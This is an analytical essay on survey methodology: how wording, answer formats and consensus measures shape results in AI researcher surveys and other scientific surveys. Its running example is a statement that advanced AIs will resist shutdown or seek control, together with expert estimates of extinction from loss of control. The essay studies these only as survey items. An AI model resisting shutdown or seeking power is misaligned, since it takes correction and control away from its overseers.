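Similar items from different surveys can also be hard to compare. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading systems in 2043 would "take actions to attain power". This was the only one of eleven traits whose median answer was below an even chance. Yet 51 percent of Field's respondents agreed with his statement, which includes control drives. The two results are compatible, because someone could expect such drives in sufficiently advanced AIs but doubt that anyone will have built one by 2043. Differences like this are easy to miss when a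 statement is shortened. In his results table, Field shortens his to "Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs", which drops "control", "spontaneously" and "sufficiently".

### How wording changed answers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format while its subject stays the same. The 2023 AI Impacts survey is the main evidence on framing effects among AI researchers, because the organisers randomly gave respondents different versions of many questions. If two random groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, something in the questionnaire must have caused the difference. The answers date from October 2023, so they are useful here as evidence about wording and do not describe what researchers believe now.

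Forecasts differed most between two ways of asking when machines will surpass humans at everything. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked another 774 about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups read an instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

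The forecast for when machines could do every job was 69 years later than the forecast for when they could do every task, and earlier surveys had found the same pattern. Yet an occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

| Survey year | 50 percent chance for all tasks | 50 percent chance for all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
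| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

To get these dates, the team fitted a smooth curve to the three pairs of years and probabilities that each respondent gave, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent. The dates are therefore not the median researcher's own forecast. If half of the respondents were certain that the machines would arrive in 2030 and the rest were certain they never would, the average would reach 50 percent in 2030, although nobody gave a 50 percent chance of arrival by then.

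Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. It is a framing effect if both questions describe the same event, but the questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents to the question about occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate could easily lead someone to forecast a later date. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues add that, judging from their question testing, some people may have thought that only occupations include physical work, or that "automatable" means that employers have actually adopted the machines. Respondents were explicitly told to ignore adoption, so if some of them did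 make the second mistake, including a definition does not ensure that people use it.

A better experiment could separate three of these explanations by varying the definition (tasks or occupations), the instruction about disruption (present or absent) and the preceding questions about particular jobs (present or absent). This would make eight versions, and the 2,488 people who answered one question or the other would have given about 311 answers per version.

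The format of the answer also affected the results. Half of the respondents estimated the number of years until a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The rest estimated the probability that it would be feasible within a given number of years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50 percent point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The team does not know which format is more accurate and gave them equal weight.

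The 50 percent date for all tasks moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which is less than the difference between the two answer formats. Anyone who changed the format between surveys could therefore mistake its effect for a change of opinion. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were the same as in 2016 and 2022, so the shift between the surveys is easier to trust than any single date.

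Some wording changes make no detectable difference. Half of the people who rated the priority of AI safety research saw a definition of it with an extra example about reducing bias in AI models. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' answers.

### Four questions about extinction

The survey that Grace and colleagues report in their preprint had four questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction. One asked every respondent to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent was also supposed to receive one of the other three, which asked more directly about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

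| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

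AI Impacts considers its finding robust because the median was at least 5 percent for all four questions, but the means range from 9 to 19.4 percent. The lowest mean came from the question that required people to divide 100 percent among five outcomes. That question assumes very powerful AI and covers more kinds of disaster than the general extinction question, so one would expect its answers to be at least as high. They are probably lower because people give a disaster less probability when they must also leave room for four other outcomes.

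The mean probability was also 3.2 percentage points higher for extinction caused by a failure to control AI than for extinction from AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because the first is one way the second could happen and so cannot be more likely. Based on the published standard deviations, the difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 survey found a difference in the same direction. Mentioning loss of control may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

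The medians exaggerate this difference. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, and the median reaches 10 percent once half of the group gives at least that much. Fifty-one percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more for the control question and 47 percent did for the general one, so a four-point difference doubled the median.

### Do the questions invite alarm or false precision?

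Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the survey, told Scientific American that its framing promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He objected to asking people to assume high-level machine intelligence will be built, because almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Some researchers suspected that funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that considers AI a major threat to humanity, had influenced the questions.

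In AI Impacts' reply to its critics, Katja Grace points out that half of the respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and other everyday harms before extinction was mentioned, even as an example. She doubts that funding affected the wording, since money for this kind of work has been easy to find and much of it went to paying respondents. She earlier told Scientific American that it was important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else.

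Dietterich's objection applies to the question about the long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence, but not to the three direct questions about extinction, which don't ask people to assume it will be built. Those three questions had higher means, so the assumption cannot have produced the high numbers. Van Erven is right that the scenarios are vague, but the one question that named a route to disaster, loss of control, got the highest answers, so adding detail might not make the results less alarming. The survey also let people express concern about other risks, but its extinction questions did present the subject as a matter of probability, as O'Donovan's team says.

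The charge of false precision is harder to answer. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. In the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the organisers told respondents that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked only for their "current best guesses". Grace says the results are rough estimates, but argues that policy always depends on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. The survey results can also disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

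People may not have a stable probability in mind. In a study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were almost a million times lower when the researchers listed examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X".

Grace replies that someone who believes the risk is one in a million and wants to enter a whole percentage would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also notes that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject did not give lower probabilities, although they had probably come across more examples of unlikely events. These are good reasons to doubt that respondents who write 5 percent mean a much smaller number, but they do not show that AI researchers would give the same answer as a percentage and as "1 in X". AI Impacts could test this by asking a random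 half of its next sample to answer in the "1 in X" format.

Grace concedes that answers are often inconsistent across framings, and that nobody knows how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments, and she has the impression that AI researchers commonly worry more about those than about extinction. A headline that mentions only extinction is therefore misleading.

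### Three headlines that are all accurate

Three figures from these surveys seem inconsistent. Only 3 percent of AI researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry, but the median researcher gives extinction or severe disempowerment a 5 percent chance, and 77 percent say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

| Figure | What people answered | Who answered | When |
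|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?", in their own words | 3,718 authors of AI papers on arXiv (O'Donovan and colleagues) | June and July 2024 |
| 5% (median) | The probability that future AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 authors at leading AI conferences or in one journal (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 |
| 77% | Agreement that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | Up to 111 people with a machine-learning background (Field) | Not reported |

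A single researcher could fit all three. She might worry most about misinformation because it is already happening, put the chance that AI ends in extinction or something similar at 5 percent, and agree that her colleagues should be concerned because she considers 5 percent far too high for a disaster of that size. AI Impacts' own survey contains evidence that the first two attitudes go together. Grace and colleagues report that 86 percent of those asked thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest figure for any of eleven scenarios, and that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent.

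The 3 percent figure measures priorities. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers into about fifty categories, and even the most common, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6 percent. A low percentage doesn't show that researchers dismiss a risk, because by that reasoning almost 90 percent of them would dismiss malicious use. The existential risk category is also narrow. Another 4 percent of answers were about alignment and control, and 1 percent were about disempowerment. Together, the three categories cover at most 8.4 percent of answers (using the unrounded 3.4 percent for existential risk), and less if they overlap. So the team has good evidence that existential risk is not what most AI researchers worry about first, but not that they consider it impossible or negligible.

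The 5 percent figure is a median, so at least half of the answers were 5 percent or higher and at least half were 5 percent or lower. It does not mean that researchers agree on 5 percent. According to Scientific American, the headlines in January 2024 were variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That wording treats the median as a shared opinion and leaves out disempowerment.

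The 77 percent figure depends on how respondents understood "catastrophic" and "concerned". Field's statement does not define a catastrophe, so respondents could have included a financial crash or an engineered pandemic that most people survive. It also does not separate people who think a catastrophe is likely from those who think it is unlikely but terrible. Grace's team acknowledges the same ambiguity in its own question about concern. In Field's survey, 43 percent also agreed that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated". If the same people rated both statements, at least 20 percent of them agreed with both (77 + 43 − 100). They may think that public discussion exaggerates a risk that researchers should still take seriously.

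We can't say how much of the difference between the three figures comes from the wording, because the samples and dates differ too. Putting all three questions to one random sample would show how many people hold all three views.

A headline can also be wrong because it reports the answer to a different question from the one the survey asked. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. An expert who is certain that progress will be slow could still expect 23 percent of her colleagues to call it rapid. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025)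 notes that the institute responded by changing its report to match the question it had asked.

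## Choosing a scale that separates belief, evidence and settledness

Two researchers who interpret a statement the same way can still mean different things by the same answer. If both agree with the statement that self-preservation drives will emerge, one may be reporting a firm belief, while the other may have little confidence of her own but think that the published evidence supports it or that her colleagues consider the question settled. The answer scale determines which of these a survey records.

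### What existing scales record and hide

A five-point scale records which side people are on and roughly how firmly. It does not record a probability, though researchers sometimes convert the answers into one. *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life* (Vickers, Cowie and colleagues, 2026) reports astrobiologists' answers about two announcements from 2025, one about the planet K2-18b and the other about a rock on Mars. To compare the results, it counts "strongly disagree" as a credence of 5 percent, "disagree" as 25, "neutral" as 50, "agree" as 75 and "strongly agree" as 95.

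Vickers and colleagues say in their supplement that there is no standard conversion. They try three others, so that "agree" ranges from 65 to 80 percent. One of the three sets the five steps at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, which would turn Field's mean of 3.39 for the self-preservation statement into an average credence of 58 percent.

That figure is less informative than it looks, because someone who strongly agrees may think the drives are almost certain, or may feel strongly about a claim she considers 70 percent likely. The conversion is even less reliable when the statement is hedged. The astrobiologists rated the claim that scientists had "probably" found life. Someone sure that the chance was only 40 percent could reasonably have strongly disagreed, and the conversion would have recorded her credence as 5 percent.

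Asking for a percentage avoids this problem because respondents state the probability themselves. But a percentage based on a guess looks the same as one based on years of study.

In 2009 and 2020, the PhilPapers survey asked academic philosophers about disputed questions and let them "accept" a view or "lean toward" it. "Lean toward" suits people who have an opinion but would not defend it strongly, though it could mean a credence of 55 percent or 85 percent. The survey's best feature is its list of other answers. According to PhilPapers' *The Survey questions*, respondents in 2009 could also say that the question was too unclear to answer, that there was no fact of the matter, that they were not familiar enough with the issue, or that they were undecided.

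Some of that detail disappears in the analysis. PhilPeople, a sister website, offers a weighted score for each view so that the two surveys can be compared. A philosopher's answer scores 100 if she accepts the view, 75 if she leans toward it, 25 if she leans toward another and 0 if she rejects it. "Agnostic", "too unclear to answer" and "no fact of the matter" all score 50. A philosopher who thinks a question is meaningless therefore affects the score in the same way as one who finds the arguments evenly balanced.

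Some panels of economists ask members how far they agree with a statement and how confident they are, then weight each answer by its confidence. Suppose that four of ten members agree, each with a confidence of 9 out of 10, and six disagree, each with a confidence of 3. A simple count gives 40 percent agreement, but the weighted figure is 36 ÷ (36 + 18), or 67 percent. Weighting helps if members judge their own knowledge accurately, but otherwise it gives the most influence to the most overconfident. The confidence ratings are useful even without weighting, because "uncertain" with a confidence of 9 suggests that the member has studied the question and found it open, while "uncertain" with a confidence of 1 suggests that the member has hardly thought about it.

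The IPCC uses one scale for how likely an outcome is and another for how much confidence a finding deserves, so authors can say that an outcome is likely but that the finding rests on little evidence. Confidence depends on both the evidence and the agreement among experts, as shown in the IPCC chart that Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent, high-quality lines of evidence are consistent. A single confidence rating can still hide whether the evidence or the agreement is weak, because high agreement on weak evidence and low agreement on robust evidence could both receive a middle rating.

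Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues applied the chart to their own survey, in which 86.6 percent of astrobiologists agreed that at least basic life is likely to exist beyond Earth. To rate the evidence, they asked a panel of four people at an astrobiology centre in Edinburgh, who gave it 7 out of 10 after deliberating for about 20 minutes. An anonymous reviewer thought the evidence was effectively zero. The panel had counted indirect evidence, while the researchers thought the reviewer had counted only direct evidence. They settled on "moderate confidence". Anyone rating evidence therefore needs to define what counts as evidence, particularly for a claim about AI systems that nobody has built.

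### A survey about what science has established

In June 2023, Vickers and colleagues invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to rate the statement that science "has put it beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. They mainly wanted to test a new survey method and see what a strong consensus looks like when measured with it. At almost every institution, one of its own academics sent the invitations. The email was as short as possible and linked to a "10 second survey" consisting of the statement and a five-point scale. Most people received one reminder after two weeks, and the survey closed after four.

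The team received 6,807 answers, a response rate of 33.9 percent. Of those who answered, 93.2 percent agreed or strongly agreed, most of them strongly, with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. The sample covered physics, chemistry, biology, earth sciences and health sciences. A lack of expertise does not explain why about 7 percent did not agree, because only 93.5 percent of the physicists agreed. Health scientists, whose field is the closest to the subject, had the lowest response rate, at 28 percent.

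Agreement fell as the survey went on. Of the first 4,505 respondents, 95.2 percent agreed, compared with about 89 percent of the remaining 2,302. People who needed a reminder were thus about twice as likely not to agree as those who answered promptly. Those who never answered may have been more doubtful still, but nobody can check that from these data.

By this count, the viral cause of COVID-19 narrowly fails Vickers's own 95 percent standard. Few scientists can really doubt that a virus causes the disease, so the team looked for other reasons why people might not have agreed:

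- Some may have chosen "neutral" to avoid answering.
- Some may believe that nothing in science is ever beyond reasonable doubt, an attitude that the team associates with the philosopher Karl Popper.
- Some may have found the statement too simple. One participant said that a virus triggered the disease, but that lifestyle and other illnesses were also among its causes.
- Some may enjoy contradicting accepted views.
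- Some may have answered carelessly or as a joke.
- "Strongly disagree" came first in the list of answers, which may have made people slightly more likely to choose it.
- Local circumstances may have produced unusually low agreement at a few institutions.

The team investigated the last of these. At CONICET, Argentina's leading public research institution, only 78 percent had agreed. In December 2023 the team sent 577 of its scientists a new statement in Spanish, which translates as "Scientific evidence shows us that COVID-19 is caused by a virus". Of the 143 who replied, 127 strongly agreed, 15 agreed and one was neutral, so more than 99 percent agreed.

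The team suggests two explanations for the earlier result. "Beyond reasonable doubt" can feel clumsy to scientists in Argentina, and some of them may have analysed it word by word. The local organiser had also introduced herself as a philosopher, so they may have thought she was testing their sensitivity to philosophical subtleties. This was not a controlled experiment, because six months had passed and the team did not assign the two wordings at random. But a fifth of these scientists are unlikely to have changed their minds about the virus in that time, so the wording probably explains much of the difference.

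The original statement combines three claims: that a virus causes COVID-19, that the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt, and that science has reached that point. A follower of Popper could be 99.9 percent sure of the first claim and still reject the second. A physicist who has never read a paper on virology could accept all three because she trusts virologists. Asking scientists what they believe measures their own judgement of the disease, while asking what science has established also measures how high they set the bar for proof and what they think of other scientists' work.

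Even universities that took part in the project left out this distinction when they announced the result. Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus* states that 93.2 percent agreed that "COVID-19 is caused by a virus". Linköping University (2025) described the result the same way, although it quoted the full statement higher up the page and noted that some participants might object to "beyond reasonable doubt".

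The mistake could be much more serious in a survey about AI. Suppose organisers asked researchers to rate the invented statement "Science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that sufficiently advanced AIs will protect themselves". A researcher who thinks it 80 percent likely that such AIs will protect themselves should disagree, because that leaves plenty of room for doubt. If most researchers shared her view, a journalist who dropped the opening clause would report that they reject the idea, even though they consider it likely.

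Vickers and colleagues recommend treating the 93 percent as a baseline. If a later survey used the same method and the same clause about reasonable doubt, a result of about 93 percent would count as a solid consensus, even though it is well short of 100. This baseline is sensible for surveys of the same design, but it provides no benchmark for Field's statement, which is about AI systems themselves and not about what science has shown.

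### Two people who answer 50 percent

Asking for a personal credence avoids confusion about what science has established, but it does not separate ignorance from balanced evidence. Suppose two invented respondents, Ana and Ben, grade the conditional version of the previous section's self-preservation statement. It says, in short, that an AI that outperforms the best human scientists will resist shutdown in most of the settings where it works, even if nobody trains it to protect itself.

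Ana builds recommendation systems and has never read anything on the subject. She answers 50 percent because she has no reason to favour either side. Ben has spent three years running shutdown tests. He also answers 50 percent, because about half of the tests he knows of support each side.

New evidence makes the difference clear. Suppose Ana and Ben both treat each test on a present system as a random sample of the settings where the future AI will work. This assumption is generous, but it simplifies the calculation. They don't know s, the share of settings in which the AI would resist shutdown, and the statement is true if s is more than one half. Ana considers every value of s equally likely. Ben began with the same view but has since seen 20 tests, and the system resisted in ten of them.

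Both then read about one more test, in which the system resisted shutdown. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each value of s changes in proportion to how strongly that value predicted the result. Ana's probability that s is more than one half rises to 1 − (½)², or 75 percent. Ben's rises only to about 58 percent, because one result adds little to the 20 he has already seen.

Some people answer 50 percent because they don't know the research, and others because they know it well and find it inconclusive. An average treats both answers as the same opinion. If most of these people don't know the research, the result mainly reflects their lack of knowledge, and the organisers could learn more by asking specialists. If most know the evidence well and find it inconclusive, only new research is likely to change that.

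### A four-part item for the self-preservation statement

An item with four parts would record what distinguishes Ana from Ben. Respondents would read the conditional statement and then answer these questions:

1. **Own credence.** Suppose that developers build such an AI and do not train it to protect itself. What is the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that it will try to prevent its own shutdown in most of the settings where it works?
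2. **Public evidence.** How much good published evidence bears on this question, whichever way it points? Include tests on present systems. (None, a little, a moderate amount, a lot)
3. **Expected change.** What is the probability that, two years from now, your answer to part 1 will be at least 20 percentage points higher or lower than it is today?
4. **Treatment by the field.** Do most researchers who study this question treat it as closed? (Yes, as true; yes, as false; no)

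This item is an illustration based on existing practice, and nobody has validated it. Part 1 resembles the probability questions that AI Impacts asks. Part 2 adapts the IPCC's rating of evidence but drops the requirement that the evidence be consistent, because Ben has seen plenty of good evidence that conflicts. Part 3 asks respondents to forecast whether their own answer will change substantially, since a settled answer is unlikely to change. The 20-point threshold is arbitrary, but without some threshold each respondent would have to decide what counts as a substantial change. Part 4 is related to a suggestion by Vickers and colleagues to compare scientists' own views with their impression of the general consensus. Part 4 asks only for a broad impression, whereas a prediction item would ask how other respondents will answer.

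Ana and Ben might fill it in as follows.

| Part | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Own credence | 50% | 50% |
| Public evidence | Don't know | A moderate amount |
| Chance of a 20-point change within two years | 60% | 15% |
| Does the field treat it as closed? | Don't know | No |

Parts 1 and 3 are not independent. A person who forms her beliefs by weighing evidence cannot expect her credence to fall on average, because if she did, she should lower it now. Suppose that her credence is 95 percent. It cannot rise by 20 points, so a change that large would have to be a fall to 75 percent or less. Call the probability of such a fall q. If it does not happen, her credence will be at most 100 percent. Her average future credence is therefore at most

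0.75q + (1 − q).

That must be no lower than 0.95, so q can be at most 0.2. Someone who answers 95 percent to part 1 and 60 percent to part 3 therefore contradicts herself. Ana's answers are coherent, because a credence of 50 percent could move far in either direction and so sets no such limit. Organisers could count the contradictory pairs of answers in a trial to find out whether respondents understand part 3. They should not discard those answers automatically, since people also change their minds for reasons other than evidence, and respondents may have allowed for this.

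Part 2 needs the most testing. Respondents who have read the same papers should give similar ratings. If they don't, the organisers can't tell whether a rating reflects the evidence or only the person's standards. Part 4 could fail because people may assume that others share their view. If nearly everyone who is confident in the statement says that the field treats it as true, and nearly everyone who rejects it says the opposite, part 4 would add little to part 1.

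### Why "neutral", "don't know" and "ill-formed" need separate answers

Each part of the item should also let respondents say that they don't know or that the question is ill-formed. On a five-point scale without these options, these respondents must choose "neutral", guess, or leave the item blank. Separating the answers helps the organisers decide what to do next. Neutral answers from informed people suggest a need for more evidence, while "don't know" suggests asking someone else and "ill-formed" suggests rewriting the item.

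The astrobiology surveys show that the measured level of agreement can depend on how neutral answers are counted. When astrobiologists rated the statement that life probably exists beyond Earth, 86.6 percent agreed, fewer than 2 percent disagreed and 11.5 percent, or 60 people, were neutral. In Deccan Herald's *Do aliens exist*, the researchers consider leaving out those 60 people, who may not have wanted to speculate. That would raise agreement to about 98 percent.

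The later surveys about K2-18b and Mars had many more neutral answers. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that "neutral" can mean either a middling credence or a polite refusal to speculate. But all four of their conversions count it as 50 percent, so comparing them doesn't test how much the treatment of this most ambiguous answer matters. The last row of the table shows the result of dropping neutral answers from their main conversion.

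| | K2-18b | Mars rock |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral answers | 28.0% | 40.3% |
| Mean credence, main conversion | 28.4% | 40.8% |
| Range of means across the four conversions | 25.5–34.3% | 39.4–43.8% |
| Mean credence without neutral answers (calculated) | 20.0% | 34.6% |

Both means fall below the published ranges. Either way, astrobiologists find the Martian evidence more convincing than the evidence behind the other announcement, but the absolute figures depend heavily on what the neutral respondents meant.

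The researchers doubt that the larger share of neutral answers about Mars reflects more reluctance to speculate, because both announcements were tentative. They think it more likely that opinion shifted away from disagreement. This is plausible, but the answers can't confirm it. A separate option for people who preferred not to speculate would have given direct evidence.

The PhilPapers survey offered separate options, and its results show that organisers must also decide whom to include in the percentages. The main results for 2020 exclude anyone who skipped a question or was not familiar enough with it. On Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice, this removed about 40 percent of the 1,785 philosophers who completed the survey. Of those who remained, 39 percent supported the most popular answer, compared with only 23 percent of the full group. Both figures are correct, but reporting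 only the first makes philosophers look more familiar with the puzzle than they are.

The same problem could easily affect questions about AI drives, since most of Field's respondents knew no more than the name of instrumental convergence. Suppose 100 researchers rate his statement, and 40 agree, 20 disagree and 40 are neutral. If 20 of the neutral group don't know and 10 think the question is ill-formed, only 70 people have a view on the statement itself. The share who agree is 40 percent of all respondents but 57 percent of those with a view.

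"Ill-formed" can also mean two things. One respondent may not know what "settings" includes, which the organisers can fix by adding a definition. Another may believe there is no fact about whether an AI "tries" to do anything, because trying requires a mind. PhilPapers separates these as "too unclear to answer" and "no fact of the matter". The second is a philosophical position that better wording would not change, so organisers should ask anyone who chooses "ill-formed" to explain in a sentence what is wrong with the question.

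However, people in a hurry may choose "don't know" to avoid thinking, so the percentages would leave out some who had an opinion. To reduce this loss in part 1, organisers could still ask those people for a best guess and report the guesses separately. Ana's 50 percent would then be available, labelled as a guess.

### What a longer item costs in response rate

Four questions take longer to answer than one, and Vickers and colleagues think brevity matters a great deal. Their survey had a response rate of 33.9 percent, which they compare with 7 percent for a survey on research integrity, 14.8 percent for one on the origin of COVID-19, 15 percent for one on the well-being of scientists and 25 percent for a leading survey on climate change.

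These comparisons cannot show how much of the difference is due to length. The surveys covered different subjects and groups, and Vickers and colleagues also had the advantage of sending most invitations from inside each scientist's own institution. In their first survey of astrobiologists, Vickers sent all the emails himself and the response rate was still 44.6 percent, so a rate that high does not require an inside sender. But those scientists were asked about their own subject, which may have made them more willing to reply.

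Long surveys can succeed. The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked everyone at least 50 questions, and 23 percent of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed it. Another 487 people started but did not finish, about a fifth of those who started. In 2023, 95 percent of the people who started AI Impacts' long questionnaire finished it, though AI Impacts paid them. Payment and interest in the subject can evidently make up for some of the extra time.

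Sending the four parts as four separate ten-second surveys would not solve the problem. When Vickers and colleagues sent astrobiologists two more single-statement surveys in the months after the first, the response rates fell from 44.6 percent to 36.9 and 37.9 percent. The new statements, which concerned complex and intelligent life, may explain some of the fall, but repeated requests probably tire people too. The answers were also anonymous, so nobody could match one person's answers across surveys. With four separate anonymous surveys, organisers could not tell whether the people who answered 50 percent were like Ana or like Ben.

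An experiment could measure how much the four-part item lowers the response rate. Vickers and colleagues propose a similar experiment for a slider on which scientists rate their own expertise. They would send the survey with the slider to half of their sample and without it to the other half, then compare the response rates. For the four-part item, organisers could invite 2,000 people to answer only part 1 and another 2,000 to answer all four parts. If the response rate fell from 34 to 30 percent, the difference would be about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. Both groups would need the same invitation, stating the longer of the two completion times, because a difference between invitations could also affect the response rate.

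A fall in the response rate from 34 to 30 percent would be worth accepting. The worst-case bounds on any percentage are already 66 points apart, so widening the gap to 70 matters less than knowing which answers rest on evidence. A fall to 15 percent would be harder to justify, because the people who still answered would probably be those most interested in AI risk.

If the full item proves too long, organisers can ask everyone for their own credence and add one of the other three parts at random, so that each person answers two questions. With 300 respondents, about 100 would rate the evidence, which is enough to see whether people with credences near 50 percent tend to know of any evidence. The organisers could not compare parts 2, 3 and 4 within one person's answers, but they would also collect less detail that could identify someone, which is a concern in a small field. Vickers and colleagues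 left out any combination of field and institution with fewer than ten scientists for that reason, and many AI safety teams are smaller than that.

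## Calculating how much agreement the answers show

Survey organisers need a number for how closely the respondents agree. Reports often give only the mean, but the mean can be the same whether respondents are unanimous or completely divided.

### Three groups with the same mean

Three groups of 100 people could grade a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and have the same mean, 3, with very different answers. In the unanimous group, everyone answers 3. In the scattered group, 20 people choose each score. In the polarised group, 50 people answer 1 and 50 answer 5.

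The standard deviation distinguishes the three groups. It is the square root of the average squared difference between each answer and the mean. It is 0 for the unanimous group, 1.41 for the scattered group and 2 for the polarised group. The highest possible value is 2 on this 5-point scale and 5 on an 11-point scale, so a reader needs to know the length of the scale to interpret a standard deviation.

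William Tastle and Mark Wierman designed a consensus index that runs from 0 to 1 on any scale:

Consensus = 1 + Σ pᵢ log₂(1 − |xᵢ − μ| ÷ d)

Here pᵢ is the share of people who chose step xᵢ, μ is the mean, and d is the distance between the two ends of the scale, which is 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. An answer at the mean contributes log₂(1), which is 0. Answers further from the mean contribute more negative numbers, which lower the index.

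In the scattered group, steps 1 and 5 are two points from the mean, and log₂(1 − 2/4) is −1. Steps 2 and 4 are one point away, and log₂(1 − 1/4) is about −0.415. The index is 1 + 0.2 × (−1 − 0.415 + 0 − 0.415 − 1), or about 0.43. In the polarised group the logarithm is −1 for every answer, so the index is 0, and in the unanimous group the logarithm is 0 for every answer, so the index is 1.

The formula adapts Shannon's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is. Tastle and Tastle explain in *Extending the Consensus Measure* that entropy ignores the order of the steps, so it gives the same value to a group split evenly between 3 and 4 as to one split evenly between 1 and 5. The consensus index gives the first group 0.81 and the second 0.

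The index still depends somewhat on the length of the scale. The documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language, gives the dissention (1 minus the index) of evenly spread answers as 0.5. That is nearly exact for an 11-point scale, but on a five-point scale the value is 0.57. Comparing index values from a five-point survey and an 11-point survey can therefore be misleading.

Tastle (2010) argues in *Measuring Faculty Instructional Performance* that a mean is invalid for Likert scales. The usual reason is that the steps are ordered but the distances between them are unknown. For example, moving from "neutral" to "agree" may take more persuasion than moving from "agree" to "strongly agree". But his own index uses the mean, so the same objection applies to it.

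### Van der Eijk's measure and its rivals

In *Measuring Agreement in Ordered Rating Scales*, Van der Eijk (2001) proposed a measure called A that does not use the mean. It ranges from −1, when half of the answers are at each end of the scale, to +1, when all of them are at the same point.

The calculation divides the answers into layers, each with the same number of answers at every step it uses. In an invented example, 100 people are spread over the five steps as 2, 6, 20, 61 and 11. The first layer has two people at every step. That leaves 0, 4, 18, 59 and 9, so the next layer has four people at each of steps 2 to 5, and so on.

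| Layer | Answers in the layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 people at each of steps 1 to 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 people at each of steps 2 to 5 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 5 people at each of steps 3 to 5 | 15 | 0.5 |
| 9 people at each of steps 3 and 4 | 18 | 0.75 |
| 41 people at step 4 | 41 | 1 |

A is the average of the scores, weighted by the number of answers in each layer. Here it is 0.66. *Quantifying Polarization* (2025) gives the formula for each layer's score as

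U × (1 − (S − 1) ÷ (K − 1)),

where K is the number of steps on the scale and S is the number that the layer uses. U equals 1 if the layer has no gaps, as in this example, and falls if it has any:

U = [(K − 2) × TU − (K − 1) × TDU] ÷ [(K − 2) × (TU + TDU)].

TU and TDU count sets of three steps in which the layer uses exactly two. TU counts those whose unused step comes first or last, and TDU counts those whose unused step lies between the other two. The polarised group forms a single layer that uses steps 1 and 5. Steps 2, 3 and 4 all lie between these, and each forms one set with them, so TU is 0 and TDU is 3. U is then −12 ÷ 9, or −4/3, and the score is −4/3 × 3/4, or −1.

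A can be 0 even when answers are not evenly spread, although *Quantifying Polarization* states that only an even spread scores 0. If 25 people strongly disagree and 75 strongly agree, 25 from each side form a layer that scores −1 and the remaining 50 form one that scores +1, so A is 0. The consensus index for this group is 0.19, compared with 0.43 for the scattered group. A therefore rates the two groups equally, while the consensus index rates the scattered group as closer to consensus.

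A third measure, from *A new metric of consensus for Likert scales* (2018), gives stranger results. It treats the percentages of respondents who chose each of the five answers as the coordinates of a point, and measures how far that point is from an even spread, with 20% for each answer.

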